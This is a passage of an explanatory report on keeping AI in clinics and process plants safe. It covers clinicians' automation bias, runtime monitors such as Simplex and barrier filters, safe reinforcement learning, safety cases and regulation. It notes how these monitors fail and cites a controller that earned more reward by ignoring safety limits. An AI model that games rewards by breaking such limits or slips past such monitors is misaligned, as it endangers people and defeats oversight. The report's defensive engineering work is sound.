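Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. If doctors caught errors in notes at that rate, about 100 of the 187 major hallucinations would remain, not 19. Reading a mammogram is harder than judging whether a patient mentioned penicillin, though, and the doctor who signs a note was in the room. The experiment also used a much higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate, which could bias the result either way. Radiologists who see many errors should become suspicious, while a doctor who hasn't seen one in 200 notes may stop checking for them.

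Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. In the second case, the clinician omits something because the model did. Most of these experiments planted wrong suggestions, so they provide little evidence of how often people fail to act for lack of a prompt.

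### Sign-off, links, audits and time

As a safeguard, hospitals usually make a clinician sign every AI draft. The signature establishes who is responsible, which may encourage care, but it doesn't give the clinician any more time or information. A doctor can click "I have reviewed this note" in a second. Small and colleagues write that evidence is still needed on whether such attestations improve documentation. Making the doctor separately confirm a few high-risk items, such as new drugs, doses, allergies and the plan, would probably help more. The list needs to stay short, because a doctor will click through 30 items without checking them.

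Links to sources address the problem more directly, because people defer to a machine more when its output is hard to check. After its test, NYU Langone added a link from every fact to the original note. It also planned a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and charting time.

But a link to a source can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

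The sources mattered most when the AI was wrong and the physician had started out right. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 of 25 times when no source seemed to support the AI, but only 8 of 23 times when at least one did. They were following a cue that usually works, since the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supportive source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't.

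The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the sources at random. The wrong answers whose sources seemed to support them may also have been subtler, so physicians would have accepted them more often anyway. Still, a hospital can't assume that a doctor who opens the link will catch the error. A genuine source, quoted exactly, may concern a different stage of the disease or a different kind of patient.

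Sampling audits estimate how many errors remain in signed notes. If 19 in 1,000 signed notes contain a major hallucination, a random sample of about 160 has a 95% chance of including at least one. At five minutes a note, reviewing that sample takes about 13 hours. The hospital has to sample notes that the checking software passed as well as those it flagged, because the flagged notes can reveal false alarms but not the errors the software missed. Reviewers also need the recordings to check the notes against. An audit doesn't help patients whose notes weren't sampled, but it can show that a new version of the note-writing software is worse before it writes another 10,000 notes.

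Duke combines several of these methods. Clinicians review Scout's answers for each new use, and the approved cases go into a growing reference set. When the developers change a prompt or model, a model judge reruns the checks. This seems better than waiting for complaints, since users rated only 4.2% of Scout's answers.

None of these checks work unless staff have time for them. Scout saved 3.6 minutes per task after accounting for the time spent checking. If a hospital assumes it will save five minutes and books extra patients to match, staff will probably cut the checking.

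### Alarms in the control room

A plant operator faces the same limit on attention, but can't extend the time available. Suppose it takes two minutes to read an alarm, check the related instruments and act. In an emergency that lasts ten minutes, as at T2, one person can deal with five alarms. A cooling failure could easily set off 50, since rising temperature raises the pressure and the disturbance then spreads to equipment downstream. The operator has to choose five without knowing which alarms matter.

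An AI monitor that adds its own warnings may make this worse. Suppose it detects one real fault a month and raises three false alarms a day. Then only about one warning in 90 is real, and operators will learn to dismiss its warnings, which is the opposite of automation bias. Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but delays or suppresses some real ones.

The AI could instead group the alarms and show the operator the five most important. This is a better use, but the operator then depends on the ranking. If the AI ranks the alarm for the failed cooling valve sixth, the operator may never look at it, just as a doctor may never ask about an allergy the summary left out.

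Requiring a person to approve each command has a similar limit. ENEOS's operators could review valve positions when the column needed adjusting about every 15 minutes. An AI that acts every second would need 900 approvals in that time, more than anyone could consider carefully. Abstention doesn't remove the difficulty either. When a controller refers a decision to the operator, the reaction keeps running while the operator works out what to do, whereas a question that a clinical tool refers to a doctor can wait.

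## Limiting what an AI controller can do

When an AI controller issues a command every second, an operator can't approve each one, but a simple program can check them all and replace any that would endanger the plant. If the check works, the plant stays safe even when the AI makes a mistake.

Engineers can design a system to stay safe whatever its AI controller does. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives a medical example of this approach. After major surgery, some patients can press a button on an infusion pump to give themselves morphine. Too much can kill them, and nobody can verify in advance that a patient in pain will press the button only when it is safe, so the designers have to make the pump safe however the patient uses the button.

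### Restricting actions, range and rate

The simplest protection is to give the AI few ways to act. If it can adjust only the inlet valve of one tank, it can't open another vessel's steam valve by mistake.

Engineers can also limit the size and speed of each change. For example, an AI might control the inflow to a tank that drains at 0.5 cubic metres a minute and must not overfill. If the inflow may change by only 0.1 cubic metres per minute each minute, going from 0.5 to the maximum of 0.9 takes four minutes, which gives an operator some time to notice.

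But fixed limits don't change with the state of the plant. An inflow of 0.9 is harmless when the level is 1 metre, but at 3.8 metres it fills the tank to its limit in one minute. A fixed cap of 0.5 would prevent this, but the AI could then never raise the level, so the limit on inflow has to depend on how full the tank is.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi designed the Simplex architecture for factories where people were afraid to change the control software (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). In one of their examples, a plant never adopted a better process because the last change to its code had stopped production. Simplex lets new software run the plant, with a simpler, trusted controller as a fallback. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's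 car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give an algorithm for the version that predicts one step ahead:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the state that the command would produce by the next check.
3. The monitor determines whether the fallback could still keep the plant within its limits from that state.
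4. If it could, the command goes to the plant. If not, the fallback takes over.

The guarantee comes from repeating step 3. Each time the monitor accepts a command, it has confirmed that the fallback will still be able to keep the process safe at the next check. If the AI then proposes a dangerous command, the fallback can take over in time. This holds for any AI, so engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they update the model, whereas they would have to restart a test count.

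Simplex limits the danger from a bad AI but doesn't make the AI useful, because the monitor checks only whether the plant can recover. The AI can still waste steam or spoil a batch.

Sha reports that the Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is complex, so the aircraft should stay within the conditions that a second controller can handle. That controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years.

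The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### When the switch has to happen

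The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed, which may be well before the plant reaches its limit. For example, when a car going 100 miles an hour is two feet from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash.

For the tank, the fallback closes the inlet valve. Suppose the valve closes at a steady speed over one minute. If the inflow is 0.9 when the valve starts to close, the level rises another 4.4 centimetres before the inflow drops below the outflow, so the valve must start to close by the time the level reaches 3.956 metres. If the monitor checks every 30 seconds, the level can rise another 10 centimetres between checks, so the monitor must reject a request for an inflow of 0.9 whenever the level is above 3.856 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method, which sets the margin from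 the plant's fastest rate of change and the time between checks.

Switching too early also causes problems. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn off the F-16 system, so its designers aimed to have it act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. A plant operator who sees the fallback stop production for no reason may also look for a way to disable it.

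The designers must also decide when the AI gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the level falls below 3.856 metres, it may immediately request 0.9 again, and the valve will open and close until it wears out. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "latched" design, which keeps the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met. For the tank, the condition could be that the level falls to 3.5 metres or that an operator approves the switch.

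Engineers usually verify the fallback controller in advance, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this step. The fallback can then be another neural network, because the system checks each plan before using it. If a new plan fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed.

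The checks can be fast. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex for mobile robots. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Predicting the behavior of a whole chemical plant would take longer, but there is usually more time to do it.

### Control barrier functions

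A control barrier function allows a filter to reduce a command instead of replacing it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the condition on every command is:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The safety margin h may shrink, but each minute only by a fraction α of what remains. For the tank, h is 4 minus the level L, and α, the barrier rate, is 0.1 per minute. The level rises at the inflow q minus the outflow, divided by the floor area, so:

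(q − 0.5)/2 ≤ 0.1 × (4 − L)
q ≤ 0.5 + 0.2 × (4 − L)

At 3.8 metres, the highest safe inflow is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.54 cubic metres a minute. If the AI outputs 0.9, the filter reduces it to 0.54, the closest value that meets the condition.

| Level (metres) | Highest permitted inflow (cubic metres a minute) |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 3.8 | 0.54 |
| 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 4.1 | 0.48 |

The AI has full freedom up to 2 metres and gradually loses it above that. If it keeps requesting 0.9, the gap to the limit halves about every seven minutes, and in theory the level never passes 4 metres. Ames and colleagues value this condition in practice because if noise or a modelling error pushes the level over the limit, the permitted inflow is less than the outflow and the level falls again (last row).

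With α at 1 per minute, the filter would permit the full 0.9 at 3.8 metres. The AI could fill the tank faster, but the valve would then have to cut the flow quickly over the last 20 centimetres.

### Planning within the limits

A model predictive controller applies the limits when it chooses an action. It uses a model to plan a series of moves, for example over the next 40 minutes, and chooses only from plans that keep every predicted level within the limits. It makes the first move of the best plan, measures the result and plans again.

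Predictive control differs from filtering when a problem can be foreseen. The tank is at 3.8 metres, and in ten minutes the outflow will stop for half an hour of maintenance. The inflow can't go below 0.1, because the unit upstream has to keep running. The level will therefore rise by at least 1.5 metres during the stop, so it must be no higher than 2.5 metres when the stop begins. A predictive controller that has the maintenance schedule cuts the inflow to an average of 0.24 over the ten minutes before the stop.

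The barrier filter uses only the present level and outflow, so it still permits an inflow of 0.54. If the AI uses all of that, the level is 3.93 metres when the outflow stops. The filter then permits an inflow of only about 0.015, which the upstream unit can't meet, and the tank passes its limit 90 seconds later. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) makes the same point about avoiding obstacles, that looking ahead makes the controller less likely to run out of safe options.

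Engineers can combine the two methods. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the AI proposes. The plan must respect all limits and end in a state that a known safe controller can handle. If the filter finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last one and then hands over to the safe controller.

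In both cases, the limits apply to the model's predictions, so a planner with a learned world model can keep every predicted state within the limits and still overfill the real tank.

### Independent shutdown

The filter, the fallback and the AI often share sensors and computers, so a plant with a serious hazard also needs the separate safety instrumented system. For the tank, this could be a float switch at 4.2 metres that closes a second inlet valve. The switch would act whether the high level came from a bad command, a faulty filter or a stuck valve.

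The shutdown level has to be above the filter's limit. If the float switch were at 3.95 metres, an AI that kept requesting 0.9 would trip it after 14 minutes, even though nothing had failed. The filter should make shutdowns rare, but engineers still have to give the shutdown function the safety integrity level that the remaining risk requires.

### Where the guarantees fail

The guarantee for the tank depends on how accurate the filter's model is. Suppose a deposit narrows the outlet, so 0.4 cubic metres flow out each minute instead of 0.5. If the AI keeps requesting 0.9, the level passes 4 metres in a little over three minutes and keeps rising toward 4.5, until the float switch stops it at 4.2 metres after about eight and a half minutes. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that a disturbed system stays only within a relaxed version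 of the safe region. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can also make predictive filters fail, and they propose a recovery method.

Engineers can protect against this by assuming the worst plausible outflow. If the filter uses 0.4, the tank is safe with the deposit. But when the outlet is clear, the AI can't hold the level above 3.5 metres, so the plant can't use the top half metre of its tank.

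A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If the level sensor reads 30 centimetres low, the filter lets the true level rise towards 4.3 metres while the display shows 4.0. The F-16 system stays off if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because false data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A plant often has a better option because, unlike an aircraft in flight, it can shut down when a sensor fails.

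A correct decision can still fail if it is carried out too late or the equipment can't carry it out fully. At 3.8 metres, with an inflow of 0.9, a one-minute delay uses up all the remaining space. If the inlet valve leaks and can't reduce the flow below 0.6, the level rises by 5 centimetres a minute whatever the filter commands. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict, in which no available command satisfies both the safety condition and the limits of the equipment. It derives tests that let engineers find such cases for some systems before operation.

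Some plants have no safe state within reach. Closing the inlet protects the tank, but no change to the jacket's cooling will stop a reactor that is already running away. The fallback can also move the danger elsewhere, for example if closing the tank's inlet overfills the vessel upstream.

A single fault can disable both the AI and its monitor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex no longer protects the plant if an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the fallback. An AI program stuck in a calculation could also use all the processor's time and keep the monitor from running. Sha and colleagues recommend giving the safety program higher processor priority, and Sha later described putting it on a separate chip that operating system faults can't affect.

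### Experiments with safe reinforcement learning

Developers can also train the AI to respect limits. In constrained reinforcement learning, the software is trained to score highly while keeping its average level of violations at or below a threshold. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that this guarantee is only statistical, so individual violations can still occur. A controller that overheats one batch in 100 would meet a threshold of 0.01 violations per batch, but it would still overheat about five batches a year at a plant that makes 500.

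The guarantee also applies only to conditions like those in training. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained controllers with eight such methods to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated patients with diabetes. The target was to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). With seven of the methods, the patients used in training spent 11 to 17% of the time outside this range, and new patients spent 22 to 26%. The eighth method failed on both groups, which spent more than 60% of the time outside the range.

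This was a hard test, because each controller had trained on only one patient. Training on more patients would probably have reduced the gap, but a hospital can't train a controller on everyone it will treat.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts each patient's glucose and discourages doses likely to cause problems. In type 2 diabetes treated with a pump, the shield raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for the two controllers that gained most, to 93 and 95%. In type 1 diabetes, the gains averaged 4.5 points across the eight methods.

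The shield is weaker than a barrier filter in two ways. It makes a risky dose less likely but doesn't fully block it. It also stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because it had tended to overreact there by repeatedly advising food. This range includes the point where glucose becomes too low. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and calls for sugar.

A simpler shield with only fixed rules often made control worse. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again. For the worst controllers, however, the fixed rules sometimes did better than the predictive shield, which could only adjust the controller's own proposals. A fallback is more useful if it works even when all of the AI's proposals are bad.

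There is less evidence from industry. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, simulated three connected water tanks while a controller learned how they behaved. Without a safety layer, the controller let the water level in one tank fall to 44.8%, just below its limit of 45%, but with the layer it violated no limits.

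The method relies on the learned model estimating its own uncertainty accurately, which is hard to ensure. In a simpler test in the same paper, one common family of models produced ranges that were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so only about 34% of the time. Tonini and colleagues add a correction for this. Their controller may relax the safety condition, at a penalty, when it can't find a command that satisfies it, and their guarantee doesn't cover those moments.

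A controller's performance score can fail to show that it violated safety limits. *CAPSULE* (2026) tested several methods on simulated robots, and one of the comparison methods earned more reward on a hopping task because it ignored the safety limits. A buyer who sees only the performance figures might choose that controller.

### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery already treats patients with closed-loop control. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Designers can make the system cap each dose, account for insulin still active in the body, suspend delivery when glucose is low, and return to a preset rate when the sensor fails.

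The pump can stop adding insulin, but it can't remove what it has already delivered, which continues to lower glucose. The system therefore has to suspend delivery before glucose becomes dangerously low, just as the tank's valve has to start closing before the level reaches 4 metres. If the system acts too late, the patient has to eat sugar to raise their glucose.

Trials on patients support the approach. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a trial in which 36 adults used model predictive control for 12 days and an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor for another 12. For safety, the researchers had made the algorithm less aggressive than an earlier version. Patients' glucose was in the target range 69% of the time with the algorithm, up from 61% with the ordinary pump, and below the range 1.6% of the time, down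 from 3.5%. The automated system was working only 90.2% of the time, so patients needed another way to manage their insulin for more than two hours a day on average.

Rare harms are harder to measure. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports 1.82 cases of severe low glucose per 100 patient-years with automated delivery. The trial assigned 129 people to it for six months, so this rate probably reflects a single case, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower. In the group that entered the trial with better glucose control, automation reduced time below the target glucose range by 4.8 percentage points compared with injections.

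Developers have been cautious about adding neural networks to insulin management systems. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a small network that imitates an existing predictive controller. In 99% of cases, its dose was within 0.032 units of the original's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Engineers can check such a network dose by dose against a controller they already trust, which they couldn't do if the network had learned a strategy of its own. But the trial included only six adults, who each used the network for one week. If the pump doses every five minutes, about three doses a day would fall outside the 0.032-unit margin.

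### Why advice is harder to limit

Insulin delivery suits these methods because blood glucose is measured as a number, doctors largely agree on the safe range, and a model can predict roughly what a dose will do. Free-text advice has none of these properties. To build a barrier function for a chatbot, a developer would need a formula that is positive for every safe answer and negative for every unsafe one. The formula would have to give "Rest and take a painkiller" a positive value for a mild headache and a negative value for a sudden, violent one, even if the patient never mentioned how it started.

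Advice also lacks a safe fallback. Closing a valve can make a tank safe, but a chatbot that gives no answer may leave someone at home with a bleed around the brain. A fixed message to seek emergency care would be safer for that person, but showing it whenever an answer was uncertain would fill emergency departments with people who didn't need them.

A hospital can still limit the effects of an LLM's advice by letting the LLM suggest prescriptions but not issue them. Its prescribing software can also reject doses above a maximum, and could block daily methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, however convincing the LLM's explanation. These software checks work on structured orders, which have separate fields for the drug, dose and frequency.

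Such limits catch dangerous orders but not missing ones, so they wouldn't help a patient who needed an urgent scan that the LLM never suggested. They also depend on accurate data. An allergy check will let a dangerous order through if an AI scribe has left the allergy out of the record, much as the tank's filter lets in too much water when its level sensor reads low.

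## Standards, approval and the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a prescribing system's allergy check, it also covers the scribe that drafts the notes and the doctor who signs them, because a hospital can't tell whether the check protects patients without looking at them too.

### A safety case for an AI scribe

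The argument in a safety case starts with the intended use, because evidence about one use may not apply to another. A general practice might write that its AI scribe drafts notes of consultations in English with adult patients, and that a GP reviews each draft before signing it. The safety case then doesn't cover consultations through an interpreter until someone tests the scribe on them.

Next come the hazards, such as a wrong drug, a missing allergy or a dropped instruction. The practice then makes a claim about them, for example that signed notes will contain at most 20 major errors per 1,000. It supports this with smaller claims (all the figures are invented):

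| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts contain at most 100 major errors per 1,000 | 35 errors in 500 drafts checked against recordings | The test consultations resemble the practice's own | More patients whose accents the scribe handles badly |
| GPs correct at least 80% of these errors | A signature on every note, and staff training | GPs read each draft closely | Automation bias, or a full waiting room |
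| No update raises the error rate unnoticed | A contract that requires notice, then a repeat test | The supplier knows of every change | A change by the company that supplies the underlying model |
| The practice will notice if errors increase | A quarterly audit of 250 signed notes | The recordings still exist | Deletion before the audit |

If the first two claims hold, 1,000 signed notes still contain 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20 major errors. The last column uses an idea from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which includes templates for "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail. Looking for defeaters is useful because whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system approved.

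The second claim is the weakest, because a signature doesn't show that the GP compared the draft with what the patient said. If GPs caught errors only as often as the most experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment (45.5%), about 55 major errors would remain per 1,000 notes, nearly three times the limit.

The practice could get better evidence by giving its GPs drafts with planted errors under normal time pressure. If they corrected 170 of 200 planted errors, the practice could be 95% confident that they catch more than 80% of errors like these. It could also rely less on GPs catching errors by adding an independent software check of each draft.

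The audit needs a rule for when to suspend the scribe. Suppose the practice suspends it after finding ten or more major errors in 250 notes. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit, the practice will still suspend the scribe about 3% of the time by chance. If the rate has risen to 55 per 1,000 notes, it will do so nearly nine times in ten. Without such a rule, the practice may find 12 errors and debate what they mean while doctors keep using the scribe.

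### AMLAS

For the part of the argument that concerns the model itself, developers can use a published method called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide reusable patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages, which could work as follows for a model that warns of sepsis:

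1. Scoping. The developers identify what the model does and how its errors could contribute to harm, such as a missed warning that delays antibiotics.
2. Requirements. They turn this into something measurable, such as detecting 95% of cases at least three hours before a doctor would.
3. Data. They show that the training and test records are accurate and cover the kinds of patients the model will see.
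4. Learning. They justify the choice of model and how they trained it.
5. Verification. They test the model against the requirements, using records that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment. They show that the model still meets the requirements inside the hospital's own system, and plan what happens when it doesn't.

The developers do this work while building the model rather than afterwards. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and describes 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. Reviewers can then easily spot gaps. If nobody can produce the description of the training data, for example, they know which part of the argument has no support.

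AMLAS fits some of the systems in clinics and plants much better than others. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it is meant for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before use. That describes the sepsis model but not ENEOS's controller, which learned by trial and error in a simulator. An LLM's pretraining doesn't fit well either, and a scribe company that rents its LLM from another developer usually can't document the training data for AMLAS's third stage. The company would have to rely more on verification and monitoring, which makes the size and realism of its tests more important.

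### Functional-safety standards and AI

Plant engineers have written safety arguments under IEC 61508 for decades, but the standard contains little guidance on machine learning. Its 2010 edition lists AI as a technique for correcting software faults and marks it as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. Engineers can still use the technique if they justify it to the assessor. The entry covers only fault correction, so it doesn't address a learned model that chooses setpoints.

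ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, fills some of the gap by covering three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a model that decides when to flood the reactor's jacket with emergency cooling water.
- A conventional safety function that protects equipment under AI control, such as a fixed temperature limit on a reactor whose setpoints an AI chooses.
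- AI that helps to design or develop a safety function, such as an LLM that writes the code for the emergency cooling.

The second is by far the easiest to defend, because engineers can test the fixed limit without understanding the AI. The third is easy to overlook because the finished safety function contains no AI. It may still include mistakes the AI made, and in the controller-code experiment about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong.

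TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes properties, risks and methods without setting requirements that a supplier can be certified against. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same three uses in the scope of TS 22440 and adds the effect of security threats on safety. Part 1 of TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to contain the requirements and entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. A supplier that claims to comply with TS 22440 today is therefore most likely referring to a draft.

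### What CISA and its partners advise

In their December 2025 guidance for operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They say predictive models are typically used in the layers close to the equipment, and LLMs in business networks, where they can work on data exported from the plant.

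For AI that does act on equipment, they advise plant owners to:

- limit active control without a human in the loop
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation
- set thresholds of poor performance at which the plant makes that switch
- send data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control network
- obtain the right to disable AI features, and ask vendors to report signs that the AI gives improper advice.

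The first item allows systems like ENEOS's, where fixed limits and interlocks replace a person's approval. The agencies recognise that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice. They suggest setting points, such as a safety threshold, at which a person has to intervene, though this works only if the person has enough time to act.

The guidance is voluntary and vague about how reliable the AI has to be. In its worked example, a system that predicts generator failures has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but its false alarms only have to be "rare". The agencies also say that current AI standards are written mainly for office-type computer systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

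### When software is a medical device

In Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this test to scribes on 29 July 2026. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, including these:

| Product | Medical device? |
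|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| The same product, advertised as guiding diagnosis | Yes |
| Suggests codes for conditions that people named aloud | No |
| Offers "insights" that include diagnoses, with a disclaimer | Yes |
| Orders follow-up tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

The first two products differ only in their advertising. Errors alone don't change a product's classification, because MHRA doesn't treat an unintended output as a new intended purpose. A scribe that sometimes invents a referral, as some did in Ontario's tests, could therefore remain outside device law. MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before resorting to warnings, but its guidance generally creates no enforceable duties.

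This was a change of position. According to Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, NHS England's guidance of April 2025 treated a scribe as a medical device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. Suppliers also had to register their scribes with the MHRA as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS's list of suppliers.

Losing that requirement matters less for accuracy than it may seem. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so a Class I scribe could be registered without independent testing. But device manufacturers must also monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and these duties no longer apply to a scribe that only summarises.

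### Clinical safety standards in the NHS

Two NHS standards apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device. DCB0129 covers suppliers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their products. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports that the original scribe guidance told organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents. The current version, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, keeps this advice. It calls for a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan, and tells organisations to collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the supplier's.

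NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England only does preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. A practice that finds a scribe on the registry still has to ask for the supplier's safety case and read it.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, but changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. Participants in 11 focus groups said that the standards lack requirements for AI and that existing ways of checking compliance are insufficient. A public consultation on revising the standards was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

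### The FDA's rules for decision support

American law relies on the clinician's review in a similar way. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
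3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients or their carers generally counts as a device, according to CITI Program, a US provider of research training.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer rather than a list of options. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that the FDA doesn't define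 "clinically appropriate".

An LLM can make this exception apply where it shouldn't. If the model leaves out a second reasonable treatment, as the omissions in NOHARM suggest it might, the doctor sees only one recommendation and no sign of the alternative.

The revision also removed automation bias as a factor in the third criterion, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), and cut most of the language about time-critical decisions, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The fourth criterion therefore matters more. It assumes that professionals who can see the reasons for a bad recommendation will recognise that it is bad, but physicians in the dermatology experiment often failed to do so when a source seemed to support the AI.

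### Agreeing on updates in advance

If software is a medical device, the manufacturer may need new approval for a significant change. Once the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what could go wrong. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

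For example, the maker of a sepsis warning could plan to retrain it every six months on new records and release the new version only if it detects at least 95% of cases in a fixed test. If the maker wanted the software to recommend antibiotics as well, it would probably need a new application. The count of trials still has to restart after an update, but the plan sets the size of the new test and what result counts as a failure before the maker has a finished version it wants to sell.

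An AI scribe that isn't a medical device has no such agreed plan unless the buyer insists on one. In their joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and MHRA tell NHS boards to seek contracts that let them monitor performance, audit compliance and manage new risks, including when the supplier updates the model.

### Dates in European law

The European Union has separate laws for machinery and AI. In 2026, it postponed the AI Act's main duties through an amending law known as the Omnibus.

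| Date | What applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Machines, including those with safety components that learn |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists itself | Safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply; emergency triage of patients |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products under EU product-safety law | AI medical devices that need outside certification |

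These categories don't follow physical danger very closely. An AI that manages part of a gas network can fall under the 2027 date, but the risk of an explosion isn't enough to put an AI that controls a chemical reactor on that list. A scribe that only drafts notes will probably fall outside both sets of high-risk duties. Until the dates arrive, plants and hospitals must rely mostly on existing safety and device law and on their own contracts.

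### An advertised hallucination rate

Consumer law can apply to products that safety regulators do not regulate. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was likely inaccurate.

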